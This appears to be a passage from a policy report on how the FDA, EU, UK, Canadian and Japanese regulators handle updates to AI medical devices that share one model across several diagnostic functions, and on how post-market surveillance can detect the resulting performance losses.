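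The protocol should also state that if the manufacturer can't resolve a failure, it will record the failure and not release the change. If the manufacturer traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, it may test again, which is reasonable if, for example, someone mislabelled the test images. But a retest gives a harmful update another chance to pass, so the investigation into the cause matters as much as the original criterion.

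### The impact assessment

The third part of a PCCP assesses the benefits and risks of the planned changes. FDA recommends that the manufacturer compare the original device with versions that each include only one change, and discuss the risks of each change, including unintended bias. The manufacturer should also explain how the planned tests would keep the device safe, how one change affects another, and what all the changes do together. The assessment should cover effects on the device's other software functions and on its hardware.

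This part of the guidance addresses interactions most directly. Two updates that are harmless on their own could still reduce performance together. For example, one update might slightly lower the pneumonia scores of older patients, and a later change in image contrast might lower them again, so that some patients fall below the alert threshold.

The number of possible versions grows quickly with the number of planned changes. A plan with five optional changes allows 31 modified versions, depending on which changes the manufacturer makes. Testing each change alone and then all five together would cover only six of them. The order can matter too, because a network trained on one task and then another may end up with different weights than if it had learned them in reverse. Five changes allow 325 sequences of one or more updates. A short list of changes is therefore sensible even if each one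 is low-risk.

The larger difficulty is that a manufacturer submits its impact assessment before it has made most of the planned changes, and often before it has collected the new training data. It can predict that updating a shared backbone may affect other functions, but not which condition or patient group the model will perform worse on. Some couplings may also appear only after a particular kind of further training, as *Behavioral Couplings* found in language models. The assessment can justify broad testing, but the manufacturer can only learn an update's actual effects by testing the finished version.

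### One backbone with five functions

Suppose a device detects collapsed lungs, pneumonia, rib fractures and misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays, and bleeding on head CT scans. FDA has cleared all five functions together. They share one backbone but have separate output heads. Its PCCP lists a single change, retraining the model on new images so that it detects more rib fractures.

A manufacturer that freezes the backbone and retrains only the rib-fracture head can use the file and output comparisons described earlier to show that the other four functions are unchanged. This would strongly answer FDA's question about retraining only part of the software, but the manufacturer would still have to test rib-fracture detection in every relevant patient group.

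If the manufacturer retrains the backbone, all five heads receive different features. On any sensible reading, the specifications of the other four functions "may be impacted", so the protocol should include tests for them. Comparing the sensitivity and specificity of all five functions with two earlier versions takes 20 comparisons, or 200 if the manufacturer reports results separately for ten patient groups. The table shows how the guidance would apply to different results.

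| Result of retraining the backbone | What follows |
|---|---|
| Rib-fracture detection improves and the other functions meet their criteria | The manufacturer can release the update under the plan |
| Rib-fracture detection improves but pneumonia detection fails its criterion | The manufacturer should not release the update |
| Pneumonia detection gets worse but the plan has no criterion for it | The update can pass the plan's tests |
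| Pneumonia detection improves and the manufacturer wants to claim this | A new submission is probably necessary |
| The model can now detect fluid around the lungs and the manufacturer wants to add this function | A new submission is necessary |

The third result is the most worrying because the manufacturer might not know about the loss. If it did know, it would still have duties under its quality system. An authorised plan does not guarantee that anyone tested pneumonia detection. That depends on whether the manufacturer proposed a test, or FDA's reviewers asked for one, before FDA authorised the plan.

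Even when testing under the plan detects the loss, the plan may not cover the obvious repairs. The manufacturer could lower the pneumonia alert threshold, or keep the old backbone for pneumonia and use the new one for rib fractures. Neither repair is part of a plan to retrain for rib fractures, so the manufacturer would have to assess either one as a separate change, which might need its own submission.

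FDA's feeding tube example is the closest to this case. The manufacturer retrains its model on the same image collection to detect collapsed lungs, and the new function matches the sensitivity and specificity of the feeding tube function. FDA requires a new submission because the plan didn't include the new function, but it doesn't state whether feeding tube detection changed. None of the six scenarios involves one function getting worse because the manufacturer retrained another.

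The case is harder if the five functions are separate devices, each with its own clearance. FDA treats an authorised PCCP as a characteristic of the device it was authorised with. The plan for the rib-fracture device would therefore not authorise changes to the other four, and testing "the entire device" could mean testing rib-fracture detection alone. If the manufacturer moved the other devices to the new backbone, it would have to decide for each one whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It could avoid this by leaving them on the old backbone, but it would then have to maintain both backbones.

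The next table separates what the guidance covers from what it leaves to the manufacturer. FDA reviews the manufacturer's choices, but doesn't prescribe them.

| Issue | What FDA recommends | What the manufacturer proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Other functions | Test specifications that the change may affect | Which specifications those are |
| Acceptable loss | Fix the acceptance criteria before testing | The margin for each function |
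| Gradual decline | Compare with the original and last versions | How to weigh a gain against one and a loss against the other |
| Patient groups | Identify high-risk groups for testing | The groups and the number of cases in each |
| Interactions | Assess how changes affect one another and their total effect | Which combinations to test |
| Individual answers | Consider rerunning earlier patients' data | Whether to count negative flips |

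If the manufacturer misses a loss in performance, FDA may also miss it in a later review. A manufacturer that submits a new application for another change should summarise the updates already made under its plan and the device's current performance, but FDA doesn't intend to reassess whether those updates were adequate. A summary that reports only overall sensitivity for pneumonia wouldn't show that sensitivity had dropped among patients over 80.

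FDA limits how far such a loss can spread to other products through the 510(k) system. A company that uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version from before any PCCP updates. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after FDA clears it in a later submission.

### How many manufacturers use these plans

These safeguards apply to a minority of AI devices. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that most manufacturers don't use PCCPs and called this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Brendan O'Leary, a former acting director of FDA's digital health centre, had earlier counted roughly three dozen authorised devices with plans, after a sharp rise in 2024, according to Citeline's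 *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*.

Manufacturers without a PCCP may send FDA a new submission for each significant change, or seldom change their models, so low PCCP use doesn't mean that they update their devices without any control. But they have no authorised protocol that commits them to retesting the other functions after an update.

The rules may also make PCCPs less attractive for a product that keeps gaining functions. FDA officials explained in their webinar that a plan is valid only for the version of the device it was authorised with. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, its new submission must include the information FDA needs to re-establish the plan. A company that adds a new condition to its shared model every few months would repeatedly have to re-establish its plan.

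FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance each update must achieve. It also recommends that the labelling describe updates once the manufacturer has made them and summarise current performance. A hospital could use this information to see whether the manufacturer tested functions outside the planned change, if the summary reports each function separately.

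### Proposals for generative AI

Generative models, which produce text or images, make it harder to specify a change and its possible effects. On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use them, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether FDA already has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. The comment period ended on October 19, 2026.

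Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for controlling changes that range from keeping records in the manufacturer's quality system to getting FDA's authorisation before release. A graded system could save effort on minor updates, but it would have the same weakness as the existing 510(k) rule, because someone must judge how important a change is before knowing all its effects. For example, new wording in a shared system prompt might seem minor to the dermatology team but cause X-ray reports to omit a finding that another program needs.

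How much change control an update needs could also depend on how the device is used. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a proposed risk scale based on how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. Under such a scale, the same foundation model update could need little review for a product that explains medical terms and much more for one that directs treatment. Each manufacturer would have to assess the update for its own device.

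Manufacturers normally derive their acceptance criteria from written requirements for what a device must do. Lenz, a regulatory expert at a law firm, points out that the discussion paper doesn't explain how to write such requirements for generative devices, though it acknowledges that these devices give varied answers and may change continuously. Without written requirements, a manufacturer can't show that an update preserved the specifications outside the planned change. It is easy to retest whether a device "detects 90% of pneumonia cases," but hard to retest whether its reports are "clinically useful" unless the manufacturer defines which findings must appear and how to score them.

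Lenz explains that under FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new testing after release, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. Lenz suggests that predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) could help and that FDA may also need to update the quality rules.

Early reactions differ on how easily the proposals would fit the existing system. Lenz thinks the ideas for design and premarket review fit current processes, but that some ideas for control after release may need new legal powers. The law firm Covington (2026) also finds familiar regulatory concepts in the paper but warns that they may be hard to apply to generative AI.

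They also differ on whether FDA would accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Covington sees signs that it might. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, whose author had asked an FDA advisory committee for such an exchange, welcomes the idea. For a shared model, the exchange would be riskiest in functions with few patients, where a drop in performance could take a long time to show up.

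### Changes made by a model's supplier

To write a PCCP, a manufacturer must know what it plans to change, but the supplier of a third-party foundation model can update it without asking the manufacturer. The manufacturer may also have little access to proprietary information about the model (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). FDA may also have difficulty finding out how such a model works, according to MedTech Dive.

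The discussion paper asks about changes that the model's developer initiates, and suggests a foundation model device master file as one possible source of information about them. The developer could voluntarily submit this confidential file to FDA, which already accepts master files for other parts of medical devices. According to Innolitics, the contents could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and commitments about updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file in their own submissions with the developer's permission.

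The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that manufacturers would remain responsible for showing that their own devices are safe and effective. This makes sense for hidden coupling, because an update that is harmless in one device may be harmful in another. The foundation model's developer can't test output heads, prompts or alert thresholds that it has never seen.

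Confidentiality would protect the developer's trade secrets but might leave the manufacturer with too little information to design its tests. For instance, FDA could learn from the file that an update included new skin images without the maker of an X-ray device built on the model finding out. Because the files would be voluntary, developers with little interest in medical devices might not submit one.

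Commitments about updates would probably help manufacturers more than architectural details. If a developer promised to announce each update and keep the old version available for several months, a manufacturer could run both versions on the same patients and test every function before switching. Without the old version, the manufacturer could still test the new one against fixed targets, but could compare the two only on cases where it had saved the old version's answers.

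## How do Europe, the United Kingdom and other regulators handle model changes?

In the EU, the UK, Canada and Japan, as in the US, the manufacturer first judges whether an update to an AI device needs outside review. It also designs most of the tests that would show whether functions outside the planned change have got worse. The systems differ mainly in who reviews an update and whether a manufacturer can get future changes approved in advance. Canada and Japan allow advance approval, the EU's AI Act leaves room for it, and the UK hasn't yet written it into law.

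The earlier example of a device with five functions shows how each regulatory system works. Its manufacturer has retrained the shared backbone to detect more rib fractures, which may have altered the other four functions, including pneumonia detection.

### The EU's device rules

In the EU, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices apply to a notified body, rather than a central agency, to have them checked before they go on sale. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to do these checks. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017, most diagnostic software needs this check.

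The term "significant change" has a narrow use in the MDR. A device certified under the older EU directives may stay on sale for a limited time, but only if the manufacturer makes no significant change to its design or intended purpose. For devices certified under the MDR itself, Annex IX sets different rules depending on risk:

- For class III devices, the riskiest, the manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The notified body decides whether to supplement the existing certificate or carry out a new assessment.
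- For most other devices, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned "substantial changes" to its quality system or range of devices. The notified body assesses these and decides whether it needs to do more audits.

Retraining a shared backbone would easily meet the class III test, because it changes the features that all five output heads receive. But a device that flags scans for a radiologist probably falls into a lower class, where the manufacturer has more discretion to treat retraining as routine.

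In either class, the manufacturer remains responsible for the other four functions, because the MDR requires a device to perform as its manufacturer intended. But the MDR sets no non-inferiority margin or minimum number of patients for showing that an updated device still does so. A notified body could so receive strong evidence on rib fractures and very little on pneumonia, unless its reviewers ask for more.

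### The AI Act's separate test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second test. It classes AI devices that need review by a notified body as high-risk. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check before sale) after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either alters the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the Act's requirements. Those requirements include accuracy, data quality and human oversight, so a change that makes a device worse at detecting pneumonia could count even if the device's purpose stays the same.

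The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together national device authorities, published joint guidance with the EU's AI Board on the AI Act and the MDR. One notified body may assess a device under both laws at once (MDCG, 2025). But the manufacturer has to apply two tests to each change, because a substantial modification under the AI Act isn't automatically a significant or substantial change under the MDR, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* explains. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA*, expects the two tests to be hard to align.

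For example, a manufacturer that switches to training images whose origin it can't document could breach the AI Act's data rules, even if the device works as well as before. Conversely, a planned retraining that alters many pneumonia alerts might pass the AI Act's test but still need the notified body's review under the MDR.

For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 of the AI Act exempts changes to the system "and its performance" from a new conformity assessment if the manufacturer determined them in advance, the original technical documentation described them and the first assessment covered them. The Act has much the same effect for ordinary retraining, because its definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the first assessment foresaw.

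Suppose the first assessment covered retraining the backbone to detect more rib fractures. The retraining would then be exempt, but the exemption arguably wouldn't cover a resulting fall in pneumonia detection, which was never part of the plan. The Act doesn't directly address unforeseen side effects. The manufacturer could avoid this uncertainty by setting limits for all five functions in the original documentation, so that any version outside them would clearly fall outside the plan.

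The exemption applies only to the AI Act. The MDR has no equivalent rule for such plans, so a change that the AI Act exempts may still need review as a change to the device.

### Dates and proposed amendments

The AI Act's high-risk rules don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on August 2, 2027, the date in the joint guidance, but the EU's "Digital Omnibus on AI" postponed them. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for AI in regulated products as August 2, 2028.

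According to Bird & Bird, a device already on sale when the high-risk rules start will come under them only if its design changes significantly. If the cut-off has moved with the new date, releasing the retrained backbone in July 2028 would leave the five-function device outside the rules, while releasing it that September could bring the whole device under them. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to rush out large updates before the deadline or avoid them afterwards.

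The EU may still remove the double test. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as LexisNexis reported in *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to products in Section B, but the EU takes them into account when it writes rules for that sector. If this happens, manufacturers would no longer have to test each update directly against the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification.

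Industrial AI won an exemption in the Digital Omnibus negotiations, but medical devices did not, according to the industry association MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026). As a partial remedy, the omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where a sector's own law gives equivalent protection.

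The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the revision of the MDR to settle the overlap (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). RAPS reports that the European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal (*EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica (*La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

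The member states' governments adopted their own position on December 8, 2026. In *Medizinprodukte*, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that this position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Testing companies have a financial interest in keeping these checks. But a notified body may be the only outsider to ask about pneumonia detection before the update reaches hospitals.

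### When another company supplies the model

A device's backbone may be a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The AI Act gives the supplier of such a model its own duties, which began to apply in August 2025, three years before the high-risk rules reach medical devices. These duties apply wherever the supplier is based, under the scope provisions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

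Under Article 53, the supplier must keep technical documentation for the authorities. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. It must keep both up to date. Free and open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Article 53 doesn't require the supplier to announce an update in advance, keep the old version available or test how the update affects medical products. A supplier could replace the model and revise its documentation on the same day, before the manufacturer had tested any of the device's five functions.

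Article 25 may help more. It requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could include notice of updates, but the Act doesn't list notice as a required term. This duty will apply to medical devices only from August 2028. It could matter most for a backbone trained only on medical scans, which may be too specialised to count as a general-purpose model and so may fall outside Article 53.

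The device maker must still find out that the model has changed, test the device, judge the change under each law and tell the notified body where necessary. Little in the law helps it find out about changes, so its contract with the supplier should fix the model version and require notice before any replacement.

### The UK's position

Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, but Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 based on the older EU directives. An Approved Body, the British counterpart of a notified body, certifies most diagnostic software. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the system. The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, though a British company that sells in the EU must comply with it there.

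Great Britain has no formal AI-specific definition of a significant change. The NHS's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment* gives bug fixes as an example of a minor change. Its examples of significant changes are a new use and software that makes a decision that previously required user input. It refers manufacturers to guidance for EU notified bodies for more detail. Retraining a backbone doesn't fit neatly into either category, so the manufacturer of the five-function device would have to make its own case to its Approved Body.

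MHRA supports PCCPs, but they aren't yet part of UK law. The agency had promised its own PCCP guidance for 2024, but in June 2026, MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) still listed such guidance among its recommendations, along with AI-specific advice on which changes are significant. The AI Airlock is a programme in which MHRA and developers explore how existing rules apply to real products.

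MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes a February 2026 meeting where regulators, doctors, companies and researchers discussed three products and tried out MHRA's draft flowchart for identifying significant changes. The flowchart starts with the device's intended purpose, then covers the change to the product or model, and then its impact. The results are participants' opinions, not measurements of real updates, and MHRA doesn't treat them as policy.

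Some participants thought that adding training data from an already validated patient population might not be a significant change, while adding data for a new population generally would be. For the five-function device, adding more rib-fracture images from the same hospitals could therefore look minor. But participants also considered subgroup performance and downstream effects critical, and felt that a change's significance can't be judged on technical grounds alone. On that view, the manufacturer couldn't call the update minor without checking the other four functions.

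Participants also felt that a PCCP shouldn't include changes that the manufacturer can't adequately monitor. This could exclude many updates to a shared backbone. If a hospital sees only a few cases of a condition each year, a drop in performance would take years to show up in its results. Participants discussed this problem for Eye2Gene, a research tool that uses retinal scans and genetic data to identify inherited eye diseases. Few patients have each disease, and genetic tests that could confirm the tool's answers may take a long time.

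As Eye2Gene covers more genes, a fixed test set becomes less representative of how the tool is used, but changing the test set also changes the standard for judging updates. Running the old and new versions of the tool on both the old and new test sets, much as Burgon and colleagues at the FDA propose, would separate the effect of the update from the effect of the new data.

The workshop came closest to addressing hidden coupling in its discussion of generative models, which focused on an NHS tool that uses a large language model to summarise patient records. Developers can change the tool's foundation model, the rules that control its workflow, the information it receives or its settings, and a change to one can indirectly affect the others. Participants thought that small prompt changes might fit within a PCCP, but that switching to another version of the foundation model would usually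 fall outside it.

That distinction would make many supplier updates subject to fresh review, provided the manufacturer knows about them. Participants were unsure how to handle changes to an underlying model that aren't clearly visible. They also noted that ordinary regression tests, which rerun old cases and check for the same output, don't work well when a model can answer the same question in different ways. A second AI system could grade the answers, but it might miss the same errors as the first.

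Participants strongly agreed that several minor updates can together amount to a significant change. They wanted a PCCP to track updates against specific measures, define when their combined effect requires reassessment, and set conditions for reverting to an earlier version. With a shared backbone, reverting would also undo the rib-fracture improvement, unless the manufacturer could run both backbones side by side.

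The UK's rules may soon change. In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) reports that the commission also recommended staged rollouts and continuous monitoring of new tools. The government had not yet decided which recommendations to adopt when the commission published them.

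### Shared principles, Canada and Japan

FDA, Health Canada and MHRA have agreed on five principles for PCCPs, which MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* presents. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, built on this work in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Its principles are that a plan should:

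- cover specific changes within the device's original purpose
- manage risks
- rest on evidence
- keep users informed
- consider the device's whole life, from design to withdrawal

IMDRF's advice on the other four functions closely matches FDA's. It says the manufacturer should also test requirements outside the change that the change may affect. IMDRF adds that pass criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, suited to the risk and clinically meaningful. A criterion such as "no noticeable loss in pneumonia detection" would therefore be too vague.

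IMDRF advises manufacturers that plan both general updates and adjustments for individual hospitals to consider how the two interact. When functions share a backbone, a general update to one could undo or amplify a local adjustment to another.

These principles aren't binding, and IMDRF notes that some countries may not accept PCCPs. Countries also differ on which changes need a new application, so a plan that saves a manufacturer an application in one country may be unnecessary or invalid in another. The principles also have the same gap as FDA's guidance, because the manufacturer must first decide which functions a change may affect.

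In Canada, the manufacturer of a device in one of the two highest of four risk classes must get an amended licence before making a significant change, meaning one that could reasonably be expected to affect safety or effectiveness. Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine learning devices lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in their application and then make the authorised changes without a further amendment. For the five-function device, the reviewers' best chance to ask for tests of the other four functions is when they assess this plan.

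Since 2020, Japan has had a legal route for pre-approved changes called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice). The manufacturer submits a change plan to the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which reviews it for the health ministry. Once the plan is confirmed, the manufacturer can make the planned changes by notifying the authorities instead of applying for a new approval each time. As in the US and Canada, whether anyone tests the other four functions depends largely on the plan.

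| System | What triggers outside review | Who decides | Effects outside the planned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU device law | Class III: a change that could affect safety or performance. Most others: a substantial change to the quality system or device range | Notified body | Every function must still perform as intended, but the manufacturer proposes the tests |
| EU AI Act (for devices, from August 2028) | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Notified body | A loss may count as a substantial modification, if someone detects it |
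| Great Britain | A significant change, with no AI-specific definition | Approved Body | No AI-specific rule yet |
| Canada | A significant change to a higher-risk device, unless an authorised plan covers it | Health Canada | Depends on the tests in the application or plan |
| Japan | A change that is more than minor, unless a confirmed plan covers it | Health ministry, after PMDA's review | Depends on the tests in the application or plan |

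## Can post-market surveillance catch the harm?

Post-market surveillance can catch an update that breaks a product or makes it much worse at detecting a common condition. If an update makes the product moderately less accurate for a rare condition or a small patient group, surveillance will probably find the problem late or not at all. Adverse event reports depend on someone linking a missed diagnosis to the software, and the cheapest kinds of monitoring track totals that can stay the same while the model misses more patients.

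### One missed diagnosis

Suppose the manufacturer of the five-function device releases the backbone it retrained to detect more rib fractures. A week later, a man with chest pain has an X-ray that shows a small lung collapse. The old version would have flagged the scan, but the new one doesn't, and the radiologist overlooks the collapse. The man comes back two days later, short of breath, and a second X-ray reveals it.

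The hospital now has several records of what happened. The first radiology report describes the lungs as normal, the patient's chart has the later diagnosis, and the software's log shows no alert for the X-ray. A nurse may also file an internal report about a delayed diagnosis. Staff don't have to mention the software or its version in anything they write. To connect the miss with the update, someone would have to look up the software's output, find out which version was running, and run the same X-ray through the old version.

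Staff have little reason to do that. When the software misses a patient, it shows no alert, just as it would for a healthy one. The radiologist was responsible for the final reading, so the miss looks like the radiologist's error. Even someone who checked the log would learn little from one case, because software with a sensitivity of 90% misses one in ten patients who have the condition, even when it works as intended.

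### Who has to report it

In the US, a manufacturer must tell FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause or contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report only deaths and serious injuries, and individual doctors report voluntarily. FDA publishes the reports in the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database.

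The man's two days without treatment could count as a serious injury, but the hospital or manufacturer must report it only after becoming aware that the software may have played a part. A single miss is also probably not a malfunction, which FDA's rules define as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A product with a specified sensitivity of 90% can miss this patient and still meet its specification.

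The EU's device law, the MDR, requires more of manufacturers than US rules do. They must actively collect data on a device throughout its life and, for all but the lowest-risk class, regularly summarise their findings. The MDR counts a deterioration in performance as an incident, and a serious incident can involve indirect harm, so a missed diagnosis fits these definitions more easily than the US ones. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. Great Britain introduced similar duties in June 2025. US rules require manufacturers to handle complaints but don't generally require makers of cleared devices to measure performance in use.

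| Place | Manufacturer's deadline for reporting serious harm | Hospital's duty |
|---|---|---|
| US | 30 days | Report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days |
| EU | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Varies by country |
| Great Britain | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Mostly voluntary |
| Canada | 10 days | Report serious incidents within 30 days |
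| Japan | 15 or 30 days, depending on the event | Report when necessary to prevent further harm |

In all five systems, the clock starts when someone recognises a possible link to the device. A shorter deadline wouldn't help if nobody does.

From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will add its own monitoring duty for medical devices. It will also require manufacturers and hospitals to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short, because a hospital could need well over a year to notice that a system has become worse at handling an uncommon condition. By then, it might have deleted the logs from the weeks after the update.

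### AI failures in the FDA's database

Researchers searching MAUDE for AI failures have often been unable to tell whether AI was involved. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 (25%) described a problem potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to decide.

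The failures that do reach the database tend to be easy to see. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang and colleagues analysed 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 and found that problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82% of them. A technician can see that an image is blurred or that the software has rejected it, but there is no such sign when the software gives a wrong answer on a good image. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for assessing the safety of these products.

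Recalls give a slightly better picture of wrong answers. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices that linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, so manufacturers and the FDA do sometimes find such errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The other 890 devices may have had no recalls because they worked well or because nobody noticed a problem.

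Hospital staff seem to encounter more errors than they formally report. ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that reached a patient or affected care, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. The survey is small, relies on recollection and misses errors that respondents never recognised. ECRI points out that healthcare has no central system for tracking how often AI tools are wrong. Its own network for reporting device problems now accepts reports of AI errors.

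### Four ways to monitor a model

Monitoring doesn't depend on someone suspecting the software. When FDA asked for comments on real-world performance in September 2025, it described drift detection as looking for changes in both inputs and outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Hospitals and manufacturers can also have clinicians review a sample of the model's answers, or run the model repeatedly on a fixed test set.

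| Method | What it needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Incoming data and a record of what is normal | A new scanner or a different mix of patients | A change in the model when the inputs stay the same |
| Output drift | The model's scores or alerts | A shift in the whole score scale | Gains and losses that cancel out in the totals |
| Clinician review of samples | Doctors' time and, ideally, each patient's later diagnosis | Wrong answers that are reasonably common | Rare errors, and errors the reviewers also make |
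| Fixed test set | Stored cases with known diagnoses, and access to the model | Changed answers after an update, even a secret one | New patients or scanners, and conditions with few stored cases |

Output monitoring would have worked well for the tuberculosis product CAD4TB, because any programme that kept its old threshold would have noticed referrals falling by more than three-quarters with version 7. It would have been almost useless for the Transpara update, which barely changed the share of breast examinations given the top score but missed many interval cancers that the old version had flagged.

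An update can harm one group even if the alert rate stays constant in every group. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month. Of these, 1,000 are from patients over 80, and 100 of those patients have pneumonia. The table shows what happens if an update affects only these older patients.

| Per month | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays from patients up to 80 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
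| Alerts for patients up to 80 | 810 | 810 |
| X-rays from patients over 80 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts for patients over 80 | 190 | 190 |
| Correct alerts for patients over 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Pneumonia cases missed in patients over 80 | 10 | 30 |

The new version misses three times as many older patients with pneumonia and raises 20 more false alarms. Monitoring the inputs would not reveal this, because the X-rays are the same. Counting alerts would not reveal it either, even with separate counts by age. Tracking the distribution of scores might reveal a change, but not whether the change was good or bad.

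Clinician review could find the loss if the hospital chose the sample well. A random sample of 200 X-rays each month would have only a one in three chance of including any of the 20 newly missed patients. If the doctors instead reviewed 200 X-rays from patients over 80 whose scans had raised no alert, they could expect to find about seven missed cases, up from two or three before the update. But the hospital would first have to suspect that age mattered, and it would need a different sample for each of the device's other functions.

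The quality of the review also matters. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, argued at a November 2026 conference that a hospital learns little about how often reviewers catch serious errors when a doctor only glances at an X-ray (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026)). A hospital could test its reviewers by including scans with a known missed finding in their sample.

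Of the four methods, only a fixed test set isolates a change in the model, because the cases never change. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, proposed in 2024 to repeat such a test every night to detect a cloud supplier replacing its model without notice. If a model always gives the same answer to the same image, a single changed score would reveal a replacement. Showing that the replacement harmed older patients with pneumonia would still require enough stored cases from such patients.

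### How long detection takes

Suppose the hospital knows that the old version detected 90% of collapsed lungs, and that the update has lowered this to 80%. The hospital sees 50 cases a year. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, it needs

confirmed cases ≈ (1.96√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84√(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

At 50 cases a year, that takes almost 21 months. By then the software has missed about 17 patients, roughly nine more than the old version would have. Even then, the hospital has a one in five chance of not detecting the fall in sensitivity.

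The next table shows how long it takes to detect performance drops of different sizes. The smaller group makes up a fifth of the cases, as patients over 80 might.

| Who is counted | Cases a year | Fall to 70% (24 cases) | Fall to 80% (86 cases) | Fall to 85% (316 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, all patients | 50 | 6 months | 21 months | 6 years |
| One hospital, smaller group | 10 | 2.4 years | 8.6 years | 32 years |
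| Ten hospitals, all patients | 500 | 2.5 weeks | 2 months | 8 months |
| Ten hospitals, smaller group | 100 | 3 months | 10 months | 3 years |

A manufacturer that updates its model every few months would replace it several times before a single hospital could judge one version. The times in the table are also optimistic because they assume that the hospital tests only once and that doctors confirm every case promptly. A cancer that both the software and the radiologist miss may go undetected for a year or two.

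Some missed cases are never diagnosed, which can completely hide a loss of sensitivity. For example, a hospital might expect its software to detect 90% of collapsed lungs when it actually detects 40 of 50, or 80%. If five of the ten missed patients recover without a diagnosis, the hospital counts only 45 cases and calculates a sensitivity of 89%, close to what it expected.

### Pooling hospitals and keeping the old version

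Pooling data reduces harm as well as delay. If ten hospitals monitor the update separately, each needs 86 cases, and together they will have about 86 additional missed patients by the time they have enough. If they share their data, they need 86 cases in total, with about nine additional missed patients.

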